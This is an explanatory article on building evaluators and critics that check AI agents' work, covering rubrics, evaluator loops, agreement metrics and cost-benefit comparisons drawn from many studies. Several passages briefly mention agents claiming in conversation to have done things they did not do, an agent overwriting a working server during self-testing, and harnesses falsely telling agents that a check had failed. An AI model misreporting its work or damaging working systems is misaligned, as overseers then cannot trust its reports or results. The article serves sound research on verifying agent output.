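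One good evaluator can be more accurate than a large panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

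## Giving the evaluator criteria and access to evidence

Even a well-chosen evaluator will approve bad work if its instructions don't specify what to check, or if it has no evidence to check the work against. The instructions can include a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for grading an output. The evaluator also needs access to evidence such as source files, web pages or the running program.

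### Writing a rubric that can be graded

Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the company's Outcomes feature, contrasts the criterion "The data looks good" with the criterion that a data file contains a price column with numeric values. An evaluator could judge the vague criterion differently each time, whereas anyone can check for the column by opening the file. The checkable criterion also covers much less, since a column of wrong prices would pass. A builder who cares about the prices has to add a criterion for them, such as that every price matches the supplier's current list.

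Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, give the example of an agent that writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging stations for electric cars. The agent's instructions list seven topics, including demand charges, the fees that an electricity company bases on a customer's peak use. If the rubric only required the brief to cover demand charges, the evaluator could find a paragraph on the subject and pass it without opening any sources. Nowicki and Bhat say that evaluators approve everything by default, and that most first drafts pass this way. Their rubric instead requires a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a percentage of operating costs.

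They also advise requiring the evaluator to produce evidence before it passes anything, such as a page it fetched or a formula it traced. The rubric should define what counts as proof but leave the method open, because if it prescribes a command that isn't available, the check may silently fail to run. It should also rule out likely shortcuts, as theirs does by forbidding the evaluator from using a copy of the page elsewhere to confirm a dead link. And it should list what to ignore, or the loop will use up rounds on matters of style.

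If an evaluator is too strict, the generator may spoil correct work in response to a mistaken objection. Nowicki and Bhat understate this risk when they argue that an overly strict evaluator adds an extra round, while an overly lenient one ends the loop with a bad version.

A builder with no rubric can show a model a good example of the document, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into criteria. Anthropic's documentation says this often works better than starting without an example.

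The generator can see the criteria too, which helps it work toward them. But it is still grading its own work, and Nowicki and Bhat say it won't reopen a page it has already cited or notice that a quotation differs slightly from the original. An evaluator with its own context has only the rubric and the finished brief, so it has to open a cited page to see what it contains.

### Anthropic's Outcomes

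Outcomes, which Martin's agents used for their twenty-round contest, turns this into a standard loop. The developer writes a task description for the agent and a rubric for the evaluator. When the agent finishes a draft, the software starts an evaluator in a separate context, with the same model and tools as the agent. The evaluator judges the draft on each criterion. If the draft fails any of them, the agent receives the evaluator's explanation and revises the draft, and a new evaluator checks the whole draft again.

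The loop allows three rounds by default and twenty at most. It stops at the limit even if the latest version still fails, so the developer's software should check how the loop ended before using the files. If the rubric doesn't fit the task, for example because the two contradict each other, the loop reports a failure and stops.

Nowicki and Bhat's brief took 13 minutes and three evaluations. The first draft gave no figure for demand charges. It also cited a news site for the losses of EVgo, a charging company, although the rubric required the company's annual or quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The second draft gave a figure of $20 per kilowatt and cited a document on the regulator's website, but the evaluator identified it as an EVgo press release and rejected it. The third draft cited the annual report, and the evaluator passed all seven topics and all six citations.

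The evaluator probably shouldn't have accepted the agent's citation for EVgo's loss. The rubric required each quoted passage to support its claim, but the quoted passage is only a table heading and contains no loss figure. The rubric also asked for the company's most recent report. The agent cited the one for 2024, but the run took place in May 2026, when a listed company would normally have filed several newer ones. The evaluator missed this even though it had applied a fine distinction between two kinds of document. Both requirements were already in the rubric, so stating them more clearly might not have helped. It might have helped to require the evaluator to copy out the filing date and the sentence containing the figure.

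Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using Outcomes had success rates up to 10 points higher than agents in "a standard prompting loop", with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. On internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint slides. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks, the model, the success rates before and after, or the cost. It also did not say whether the two increases are relative or in percentage points. If success started at 50%, a relative increase of 8.4% would be 4.2 points.

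It is also unclear what Anthropic compared. The earlier launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, credits the whole product with an improvement of up to 10 points in tests of structured file generation. Outcomes is one part of that product, which also manages the agent's tools and context and recovers from errors. If both announcements refer to the same tests, those other parts may have produced some of the gain. Anthropic did not say whether the agent in the standard loop had the rubric in its instructions, so readers cannot separate the effect of the evaluator from the effect of giving the agent the rubric.

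### Checking claims against the source files

VeriHarness, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, uses the same model as generator and evaluator. The evaluator has ten finished attempts at the task, the files the generator worked from, and tools to search those files and run calculations. It works without a rubric for each task and has no access to the benchmark's answers or grading criteria.

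In the earlier example about a company's 2025 revenue, two attempts gave 100 million dollars and a third gave 120 million. One copy of the model, the *disagreement resolver*, looks for the check that would best distinguish between the figures. Here it looks up the version history, finds that the report that gave 120 million replaced the draft that gave 100 million, and rules out the lower figure. It could have rejected both figures if the evidence had contradicted both, and it would have left the question open if the evidence had been inconclusive.

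Meanwhile, a second copy, the *consensus challenger*, examines what the attempts have in common, working in a separate context. No attempt offers an alternative to dollars, so the challenger has to think of ways the shared answer could be wrong. It compares the label with the information stored with the source and finds that the currency is euros. It also tests shared interpretations, such as which period a question refers to, and looks for requirements that every attempt overlooked.

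A third copy then reads both sets of findings in a fresh context. It picks the attempt with 120 million, changes dollars to euros, and delivers the report with a record of the checks. If a question remains open, it includes both readings in the report if the format allows.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on five sets of office tasks, including legal and banking questions, business spreadsheets and code changes. Every method used the same ten attempts. The table gives average scores across the five sets, each of which has its own scoring scale.

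| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Evaluator scores the ten attempts by reading them | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Evaluator compares attempts in pairs | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Evaluator with files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Evaluator with files and tools, plus revision | 50.7 | 53.1 |
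| VeriHarness with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best attempt every time | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Voting and plain reading gained at most one point. Giving the evaluator files and tools gained about two, roughly half of what VeriHarness gained by selection. Revision raised VeriHarness's gains to the 6.2 and 6.4 points mentioned earlier. Always picking the best attempt would have gained 15.5 points with Gemini and 13.5 with Claude, and VeriHarness gained less than a third of that by selection.

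Much of the advantage over a simpler evaluator with tools seems to come from written advice. VeriHarness includes 18 short guides, some with scripts, on how to read each type of file and what tends to go wrong in it. For example, one spreadsheet check is whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. Without the guides, the rest of the system scored 51.3 with Gemini and 53.8 with Claude, less than a point above the simpler evaluator with revision. Adding the guides raised those scores by 2.1 and 2.3 points. Combining the resolver and the challenger in one context lowered the score by only 0.8 points.

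A model can also write such guides. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study the system's failures on practice tasks, together with the benchmark's verdicts, and propose changes to the guides. The software kept a proposal if the practice score didn't fall. On tasks held back for testing, the revised guides scored 6.8 points higher than the human-written ones on the banking, law and consulting tasks, and 3.7 points higher on spreadsheets. Guides the model wrote from scratch also outscored the human-written ones. Rajasekaran did much the same by hand when he read his evaluator's logs and rewrote its instructions. Both approaches require a set of tasks with trustworthy grades.

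Selection cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and revision cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the cost of the ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts cost around $40, which is the main expense for a builder who would otherwise make only one.

### Disagreement as a signal

Selecting among attempts can help more when their answers differ. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, Claude's ten attempts gave the same answer to 154 tasks and different answers to 262. VeriHarness selected attempts that scored 6.1 points above the average on the tasks where answers differed, but only 0.6 points above it where they agreed, since there was little to choose between. A builder who already has several attempts can therefore compare them first and run the selector only where they differ.

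Even when all ten attempts at these tasks agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. A language model applied the experts' grading criteria, so some of those verdicts may be mistaken. The challenger has to find an error shared by all the attempts before a revision can correct it. With Claude, VeriHarness raised the average score across all five sets from 49.6 for a single attempt to 52.6 with only the challenger and 54.3 with only the resolver.

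On the banking, law and consulting tasks, the challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it sometimes stopped checking too early. In about 70% of the shared errors it let through, it had checked a correct intermediate result but not the later step that contained the error. For instance, it might confirm two years' revenue and never check the growth rate calculated from them. The guides that Claude developed for these tasks and for spreadsheets both came to include a warning not to count a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the attempts, because repeating a calculation with the same wrong definition will produce the same wrong number.

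### Comparing the evaluator with people

An evaluator needs testing before anyone relies on it. The most direct test is to have people judge a sample of outputs against the same criteria, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, and then compare the two sets of verdicts.

Given specific yes-or-no criteria, models can agree with human judgments most of the time. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two people independently made 852 such judgments. They agreed on 89.6%, and a single model verdict agreed with one of them 89.9% of the time on average. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found 89.3% agreement between a small model and human judgments on 664 rubric items.

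Raw agreement can be misleading when most outputs are right, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ). It has the same formula as CAPA, the measure of similarity between models, but here chance agreement depends on how many answers the evaluator accepts and how many are correct. The kennel evaluator gave the right verdict on 84 of 100 answers. It accepted 64 answers, and 60 of the 100 were correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40, or 52.8%. Its κ is therefore (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528), or 0.66. An evaluator that accepted all 100 answers would be right on 60% of them and have a κ of 0. Because κ doesn't distinguish between missed errors and wrongful rejections, researchers still need the true positive rate and error detection rate.

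Agreement between several evaluators can't replace comparing their verdicts with people's, because a clearer rubric can make every evaluator apply the same wrong standard. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five models from three developers graded outputs, and another model rewrote the parts of the rubric on which they disagreed most. These rewrites increased agreement among the five models more than rewrites of arbitrary parts did, but brought their verdicts no closer to the human ones.

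### Testing with pairs of known quality

Human judgments are expensive, and people find it hard to score consistently on a scale. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) therefore creates pairs of outputs in which one should be better. For a customer service task, such as changing a flight, a small model writes instructions that make the agent perform well, acceptably or badly on one criterion. An agent that does badly on friendliness, for example, might be cold and brief. The agent does the task twice, with different instructions each time, and the pair is kept only if two small models prefer the output meant to be better. Making 1,000 pairs cost $23.63.

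Six people checked a sample of 150 pairs. The intended ranking matched the majority's judgment for 73% of the pairs before the small models discarded any, and for 85% of the pairs that remained.

Chang and colleagues then tested 25 models as evaluators. Each model separately scored the two conversations on a scale from 0 to 1, and was right if it gave the better one a higher score. Accuracy ranged from 36.8% for Qwen3-4B to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5, with an average of 70.1%. Because the intended rankings are imperfect, small differences among the best models are weak evidence that one is a better evaluator than another.

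Accuracy varied with the criterion. Claude Opus 5 was right on 96% of the pairs for friendliness, 85% for whether the agent had solved the problem, and 73% for clarity. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same score for friendliness, but only 74% for solving the problem and 64% for clarity. If a rubric has several criteria, it is therefore worth testing the evaluator on each one separately. On average, the models were also less accurate at telling good work from acceptable work (63%) than acceptable work from bad (73%), which matters if the evaluator is used to improve work that is already decent.

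Many of the errors were ties, which counted as wrong. Qwen3-4B gave both conversations the same score in 57% of pairs. When its scores differed, it scored the better conversation higher about 85% of the time, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 5. The pairs Qwen3-4B didn't tie may have been easier, though. More lenient models also tended to be less accurate. An evaluator that often gives ties may improve with a finer scale or by seeing both outputs together, but Chang and colleagues didn't test either change.

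These figures measure ranking, so they are most relevant to selection. A gate also needs a threshold, and an evaluator can rank every pair correctly and still accept both outputs in a pair.

### Testing with executable checks

When software can determine whether work is correct, it can also test the evaluator. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Veritas* for evaluators that are programs. An AI agent reads a task and, without seeing a solution, writes a program to check other agents' work on it. The researchers then run that program on results they have already checked for correctness with the benchmark's official tests.

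Their way of making test cases is useful for any evaluator. They start with a correct solution, which must pass, and an attempt that does nothing, which must fail. They make near-misses by leaving out one step or changing one value slightly. They also add something harmless to the correct solution, such as an extra search, to make a version that should still pass. For tasks that produce files, they multiply a number by 1.1, delete a record or cut off the end of the file, then check whether the change made the result wrong.

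The programs that Veritas produced with the model GLM-5.2 had a κ of 0.79 on customer service tasks, 0.72 on software repairs, 0.55 on scientific computing and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks. On all four, they did better than the programs that seven standard agent harnesses produced with the same model.

The programs were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of incomplete or damaged solutions, but accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. *VerifierBench* found a similar weakness in checks for coding tasks. Making more attempts may not fix this, because a program that rejects a correct answer will reject it every time.

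Some of the strictness came from missing evidence. In one task, an airline customer with silver membership was entitled to one free bag. The agent that wrote the check didn't have the airline's policy, so it looked at existing bookings in the same fare class, found none with a bag, and wrote a program that required zero bags. That program rejected a correct booking. When the agent also had a library of rules from other airline tasks, it worked out that the allowance depends on membership and accepted the booking.

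A check that relies on the conversation can be too lenient, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. In one case, a bank's agent was supposed to verify a customer's identity and record this in the database. One checking program accepted a run with no such record because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. The program that Veritas produced checked the database and rejected the run. Zhang, Bai and colleagues recommend never letting the conversation overrule the resulting state when that state can settle the question.

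Official tests also have faults, mostly that they accept wrong solutions. On 33 of 146 customer service tasks, the official test accepted at least one near-miss. In another benchmark, the official check for a medical-style survival analysis passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. A builder who plans to use existing tests as the standard for an evaluator should first check that the tests reject a few near-misses.

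Most of the test cases in *Veritas* and all the pairs in *PADMÉ* contain deliberate differences, which may be easier to spot than a generator's natural mistakes. The generator's own failed attempts therefore belong in the test set too. It is best to reserve some cases for the final test, because a builder who adjusts the rubric until every known case comes out right will overestimate how well it works on new ones.

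## Comparing a separate reviewer with other ways to spend the money

An evaluator can pass tests like these and still be a poor use of money, because the same money could pay for more attempts, a longer first attempt or a better generator. Telling the agent to test its own work may also provide some of the benefit at almost no cost.

### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent's work

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 designs with seven coding models, all from Chinese developers. The agents attempted 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, three times each. Unaided, they solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

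The designs differ mainly in when the check happens and who does it. Two used the initial instructions to ask the agent to run the finished work and fix whatever was wrong. Three sent similar reminders while the agent was working, either every few turns or after each edit. Eight sent a message when the agent tried to finish or, in some versions, when time was running short. In five of those, the message told the agent to look again. In the other three, it said that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had been run.

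In the last four designs, a separate critic reviewed the agent's work. The critic for all seven agents was Qwen3.7-Plus, an inexpensive model. It started in a fresh context and could run the work but not change it. If it found problems, the agent received the findings and revised the work once, and the software accepted the revision without another review.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
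|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during work | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Request to look again at the end | +0.7 to +4.8 | 1.13× for the best | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.20× for the best |
| Rejection at the end | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

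The changes are in percentage points, averaged over the seven models. The costs are multiples of the unaided cost and include the critic and any revisions.

Independent review produced the largest average gain on both sets. The best rejection design gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Verified, but it cost about one and a half times as much as running the agent unaided. A blanket rejection reopens all the work, including what was already right, and a typical Terminal-Bench run then continued for another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model. The critic reopens only the work it objects to, and its tokens cost about a fifth as much as those of Qwen3.7-Max, one of the more expensive agents.

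The cost of 1.00 to 1.04 times on SWE-bench Verified is probably an underestimate. Having a critic read the agents' work costs money, so the agents must have spent less than usual in those runs. They worked normally until the review, so their lower spending was probably due to chance.

Whether a critic is cheap also depends on the agent it reviews. The critic Qwen3.7-Plus costs two to four times as much per token as DeepSeek V4-Flash, the cheapest agent in the study. Averaged over the four designs, its reviews raised that agent's score by 3.0 points on Terminal-Bench and not at all on SWE-bench Verified.

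Reminders are the natural alternative to a critic because they cost almost nothing and need no second model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested one version, a system message after each edit, which added 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.6 on SWE-bench Verified. A critic that saw only the task and the agent's changes added 6.9 and 6.6, about three points more on each benchmark. They tested each design separately, so a critic may add less for an agent that already receives reminders.

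### A repair and a broken result

One Terminal-Bench task asks for a search pattern that finds the date in each log line that contains an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only if the address came before the date. It tested the pattern and declared the task finished. The critic tried a line with the date first, got no match, and reported the line, the expected result and the reason for the failure. The agent's first correction also failed, but after more debugging it saved a pattern that passed the official test.

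In another run, the same model found the same fault after a blanket rejection. It wrote 26 more tests, all of which passed, before it tried putting the date first. Further work alone can therefore find an error, but a specific counterexample shows the agent where to look.

Self-checking can also break something that works. Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a server that published two versions of a web page, each with a prescribed text. When prompted to test the server as a user would, it published new text to both versions and left it there, so the final test failed. To guard against this, the critic's instructions confine its experiments to a temporary folder.

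### What the critic should see

Two of the four review designs gave the critic only the task and the agent's changes, and the other two added the full record of the agent's session. On Terminal-Bench, the critics with the record did better (+8.4 and +9.5 points, against +5.9 and +6.9), perhaps because a list of changed files doesn't show everything an agent does to a computer. On SWE-bench Verified neither arrangement was consistently better, and the record made the critic 29–43% more expensive. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with the task and the changes alone.

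They also tested 18 visual tasks, such as a playable game, a spreadsheet and an explorer for messy sales data. People compared each result with an unaided version without knowing which was which. The net preference is the share of comparisons the aided version won minus the share it lost. It was −3.2 points for both initial instructions and reminders, +2.7 for a request to look again, and between +13.2 and +23.8 for independent review. On these tasks, critics without the session record did better than critics with it, and both kinds improved when they had to look at the finished page instead of just its code.

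However, much of that advantage came from one agent, Qwen3.8-Max, for which the net preference was between 71 and 92 points. The other six averaged roughly 4 to 13 points, depending on the design. Independent review still usually helped them, but by much less than the headline figure.

The choice of coding tasks matters even more for a builder who wants to apply these results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose a balanced mix of Terminal-Bench tasks that models usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. If a gain of 6.9 points came entirely from the two thirds of tasks that the models didn't already solve reliably, the success rate on those tasks would have risen by about ten points. If such tasks made up only a tenth of a company's work, the same critic would raise the company's overall success rate by about one point.

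### The cost of one more solved task

A builder who already has one review can pay for more. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried having several critics review the same version separately, and also tried several rounds of review and revision. The last column below shows the extra cost divided by the extra share of tasks solved, both relative to a single review.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per run | Cost per extra task solved |
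|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 | |
| Two critics | 64.4% | $0.60 | $7.60 |
| Two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | $4.80 |
| Four critics | 65.8% | $0.62 | $4.80 |
| Four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | $8.80 |

The first review was better value than any of these additions. This design started from 56.8%, and if it cost 1.13 to 1.25 times as much as no review, each additional solved task cost about $0.90 to $1.60.

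Four critics cost less than four rounds because the agent receives all their findings together and revises once. The critics cost about $0.14 per run either way, while the agent cost $0.48 with four critics and $0.63 with four rounds. As in Rajasekaran's music program, the revisions affect the total cost more than the checks do.

These marginal costs are rough. Each percentage comes from about 650 runs, so chance could account for much of a three-point difference. The average also combines opposite results. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

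### More attempts and a vote

Where answers are short enough to compare, a builder can skip the evaluator, generate more answers and take the most common one. Many studies gave voting and evaluation the same number of answers, which ignores the cost of evaluating them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave both methods the same computing budget. They measured the cost of evaluation as:

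Cost = S × (1 + λV)

S is the number of solutions, V is the number of times the evaluator checks each one, and λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. If a check is twice as long as a solution (λ = 2) and the evaluator checks each solution 32 times (V = 32), one checked solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones.

On competition mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the model trained as an evaluator needed eight times as much computation to match voting and 128 times as much to beat the best voting result by 3.8%. The disadvantage was smaller with QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. There, the evaluator needed four times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%.

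Evaluation looked better on hard problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong. On the hardest level of the mathematics set, the relative improvement over voting reached 30%. Voting also stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so any money left at that point may be better spent elsewhere. Singhi and colleagues found that a larger budget should still increase the number of solutions more than the number of checks on each. By their fitted formulas, a tenfold budget should pay for 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

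A newer comparison, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026), tested a system that rewrites a solution as separate steps, has models judge each step, and withholds the answer if the steps don't pass. On GPQA questions, the system used as many output tokens as eight and a half ordinary attempts. It answered 35% of the questions and got 87.6% of those right. A vote among eight attempts, with answers released only when enough of them agreed, also answered 35% and got 82.9% of those right. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +18.5 points, so the result doesn't show which method is more accurate.

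On easier mathematics problems, which the generator got right more than 90% of the time, the same system improved accuracy by at most five points and withheld 13–27% of the answers. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 problems that ran to completion failed before reaching a judge because the system couldn't put the solution into the required form, so the money spent on those problems produced no judgment.

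An evaluator may beat voting more easily if it is stronger than the generator and checks only disputed answers. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), one extra call to a larger model when the attempts disagreed gave better results than voting. When the generator checked its own attempts, the results were worse than voting on every set of problems. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts the wrong votes a method corrects and the right votes it overturns, and a builder testing such an evaluator should do the same.

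The two methods also work together. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to read a solution and return a score without writing out its reasoning. They then added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer and chose the answer with the highest total. If seven attempts at the kennel problem give 56 kilograms and score 0.2 each, and three give 147 kilograms and score 0.9 each, the method chooses 147, which has a total of 2.7 against 1.4 for 56.

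On AIME 2025 problems, a plain vote among 32 attempts was right 66.6% of the time, the weighted vote 68.8%, and the attempt with the highest score 60.8%. Scoring added only 2% to the computing cost, whereas having a large model write out a check of each solution would have more than doubled it. Someone who already pays for a vote can therefore add a cheap evaluator at little risk, if they have enough labelled solutions to train one.

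Voting is less useful for programs, reports and designs, because two good versions rarely match. For these tasks, the alternative to an evaluator is often a single attempt. In *V1* (2026), one attempt solved 40.2% of a set of hard programming problems. Generating 16 attempts and having the model compare them in pairs raised this to 63.9%, but the extra attempts and the comparisons added to the cost.

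### A longer attempt or a better generator

Sometimes the generator just needs a higher token limit. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) limited the small model Qwen3-4B to 4,096 tokens per attempt. It then compared adding a second call, in which the same model tested its answer and repaired it if necessary, with allowing a single attempt of up to 8,192 tokens.

| | MATH500: correct | Tokens used | GSM8K: correct | Tokens used |
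|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Short attempt, every answer checked | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Short attempt, doubtful answers checked | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| Long attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

Many of the short attempts on MATH500, the harder set, failed because they ran out of tokens, and a higher limit fixed this for less money than checking. Without the last row, checking would look like very good value on that set. On the school problems of GSM8K, the higher limit even reduced average token use, because fewer attempts needed an extra call to extract an answer. A builder should therefore raise tight limits on tokens, time or steps before measuring what an evaluator adds.

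A better generator costs more per run but needs no extra software. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives costs and success rates for seven models on a set of general agent tasks, and the table shows four of those models. The last column is the extra cost of running each task once, divided by the extra share of tasks that the model solved in all three trials.

| Model | Cost per run | Solved in all three trials | Cost per extra task, compared with the row above |
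|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 48.4% | |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 68.3% | $3.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $6.40 |

The price of an extra success rises here too, so whether an upgrade or a reviewer is the better purchase depends on the current model. Someone using Gemini 3 Flash should probably try the next model before adding a reviewer. For someone already using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a first review at $0.90 to $1.60 per extra success looks cheaper than moving to Opus, although those figures come from different tasks and a stricter definition of success. Sometimes upgrading costs almost nothing extra. In the study of 17 designs, Qwen3.8-Max had the same price per token as Qwen3.7-Max.

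The choice depends on how the generator fails as well as on price. A better generator may solve tasks that the old one never gets right, which selecting among the old one's outputs can't do. On easier tasks an evaluator may be enough. For example, filtering by GPT-4o brought a small Gemma2 model almost level with a larger one.

### When the gain is worth the cost

All of these purchases have to meet the same condition:

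Increase in pass rate × value of a correct result > added model cost + cost of delay

The value here is how much better a correct result is than a wrong one, including any harm the wrong one would do. Leaving out that harm can lead to the wrong choice. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares methods by dollars per correct result, but notes that heavier checking could be the better choice where errors carry extreme penalties.

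Suppose a review and the revisions it prompts cost $0.08 and take five minutes. If waiting costs $0.02 a minute, the total cost is $0.18. Suppose also that the review and revisions fix 30% of wrong outputs and spoil 3% of correct ones, as in the earlier calculation of what revision can add, and that a correct result is worth $5.

For a borderline task with a pass rate of 50%, the review adds 13.5 points, which is worth about $0.68, or nearly four times what the review costs. For an easy task with a pass rate of 90%, it adds 0.3 points, which is worth 1.5 cents, less than the review costs. To break even, a correct result must be worth $1.33 on the borderline task and $60 on the easy one. At a pass rate of 95%, the review makes the results worse, so it isn't worth buying however much a correct result is worth.

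The cost of delay varies more than the price of tokens. If the agent works overnight with nobody waiting, the review costs only $0.08, and the threshold for the borderline task falls to about $0.60. If a customer is waiting on the phone, a five-minute delay might cost more than the result is worth. A deadline can also make a correct review useless. In one of the Terminal-Bench runs, the critic confirmed that GLM-5.2's program didn't finish cleaning up after a cancelled job, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before fixing the fault.

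The same rule applies to each addition. On Terminal-Bench, going from one critic to four makes sense only if a solved task is worth more than about $4.80. Going from four critics to four rounds adds 0.3 percentage points for another $0.15 per task, which is $50 per extra solved task, assuming that small difference is real.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

Most workloads mix easy and borderline tasks, and a builder can treat them differently. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, 900 with a pass rate of 90% and 100 with a pass rate of 50%. The costs and repair rates are the same as before.

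| Tasks reviewed | Cost | Extra correct results | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $180 | 16.2 | $11.10 |
| Only the 100 borderline tasks | $18 | 13.5 | $1.33 |
| 80 borderline and 90 easy tasks | $31 | 11.1 | $2.80 |

Reviewing only the borderline tasks saves 90% of the money and keeps 83% of the gain. The last row is for an imperfect signal that misses a fifth of the borderline tasks and flags a tenth of the easy ones. Reviewing the tasks it flags still costs a quarter as much per extra correct result as reviewing everything.

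A very simple signal can be enough to decide which answers to check. Dip and colleagues trained several models to predict which answers a check would repair. A basic formula based on details such as the number of tokens and whether the attempt had finished did almost as well as the best of them. On GSM8K, 38 of the 1,319 attempts had run out of tokens. Checking those raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%, while checking the finished ones lowered theirs from 95.7% to 94.6%. Checking every GSM8K answer therefore added nothing overall, but checking only 3% of them added about a point. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

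Nearly free checks can also run first. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools for detecting faulty citations, found that language models cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools. It concludes that the models are worth the cost mainly where bad citations are common or where a person later removes the false alarms.

An agent can apply the same idea within a single task. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each action that a coding agent proposed. When the score was low, which happened at 3.4% of steps, the agent suggested alternatives and the small model picked one. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, the share of solved SWE-bench Verified issues rose from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost. When the agent instead made three complete attempts and its own model chose between them, the share reached only 75.9%, at 3.5 times the cost.

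The gain of 1.7 points isn't much larger than the variation between unaided runs (about 1.4 points either way), and the cost excludes the computing for the small model. The researchers also chose the score threshold using some of the same issues. But they reused that threshold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash without retuning it, and that agent also improved, from 72.6% to 74.3%, at 1.13 times the cost.

Better guidance can reduce the total cost. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a critic with 8 billion parameters raised one weak coding agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 25.2%. The agent needed fewer steps, which saved more than the critic cost. Replacing the small critic with Claude Opus 4.6 made the whole system five to six times as expensive.

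### Judging an idea before paying to test it

A cheap judgment saves the most when the alternative is an expensive test. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) compares quick, unreliable critics with a full test suite, and rates each critic by how much more often it passes correct work than wrong work. This difference is T + D − 1 in the formula for verifier gain. A critic with a low score may still be worth using if it costs almost nothing and the full test is slow.

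Machine-learning research is an extreme case, because testing an idea can mean training a whole model. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic trained on thousands of changes that an agent had already tried. The critic reads a description of the current program and a proposed change, then predicts whether the change will improve the result, make no difference or make it worse. The larger of the paper's two critics was correct 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more general model.

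They then used the critics to decide which ideas to test. Gemini proposed 16 changes at a time, a critic judged each one 16 times, and the system tested only the change with the most favourable verdicts. Every method had 30 real tests per task. The average score on a set of machine-learning problems was 38.8 without a critic, 39.9 with Gemini as the critic, and 41.5 with the smaller, trained critic. Nearly half of the trained critic's improvement came from the tasks on language models, but the same small model did almost as well on those tasks before it was trained as a critic, so the case for training one is weaker than it looks from the averages.

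A second experiment used the critics to train the model that proposes ideas. If at least 13 of a critic's 16 verdicts agreed, the software accepted the majority verdict. Otherwise it ran a real test. Only 36.3% of the ideas needed a real test, so a budget of 10,000 tests lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. After training, the smaller proposer scored 25.2 on the same set of problems, compared with 19.6 when every idea got a real test during training.

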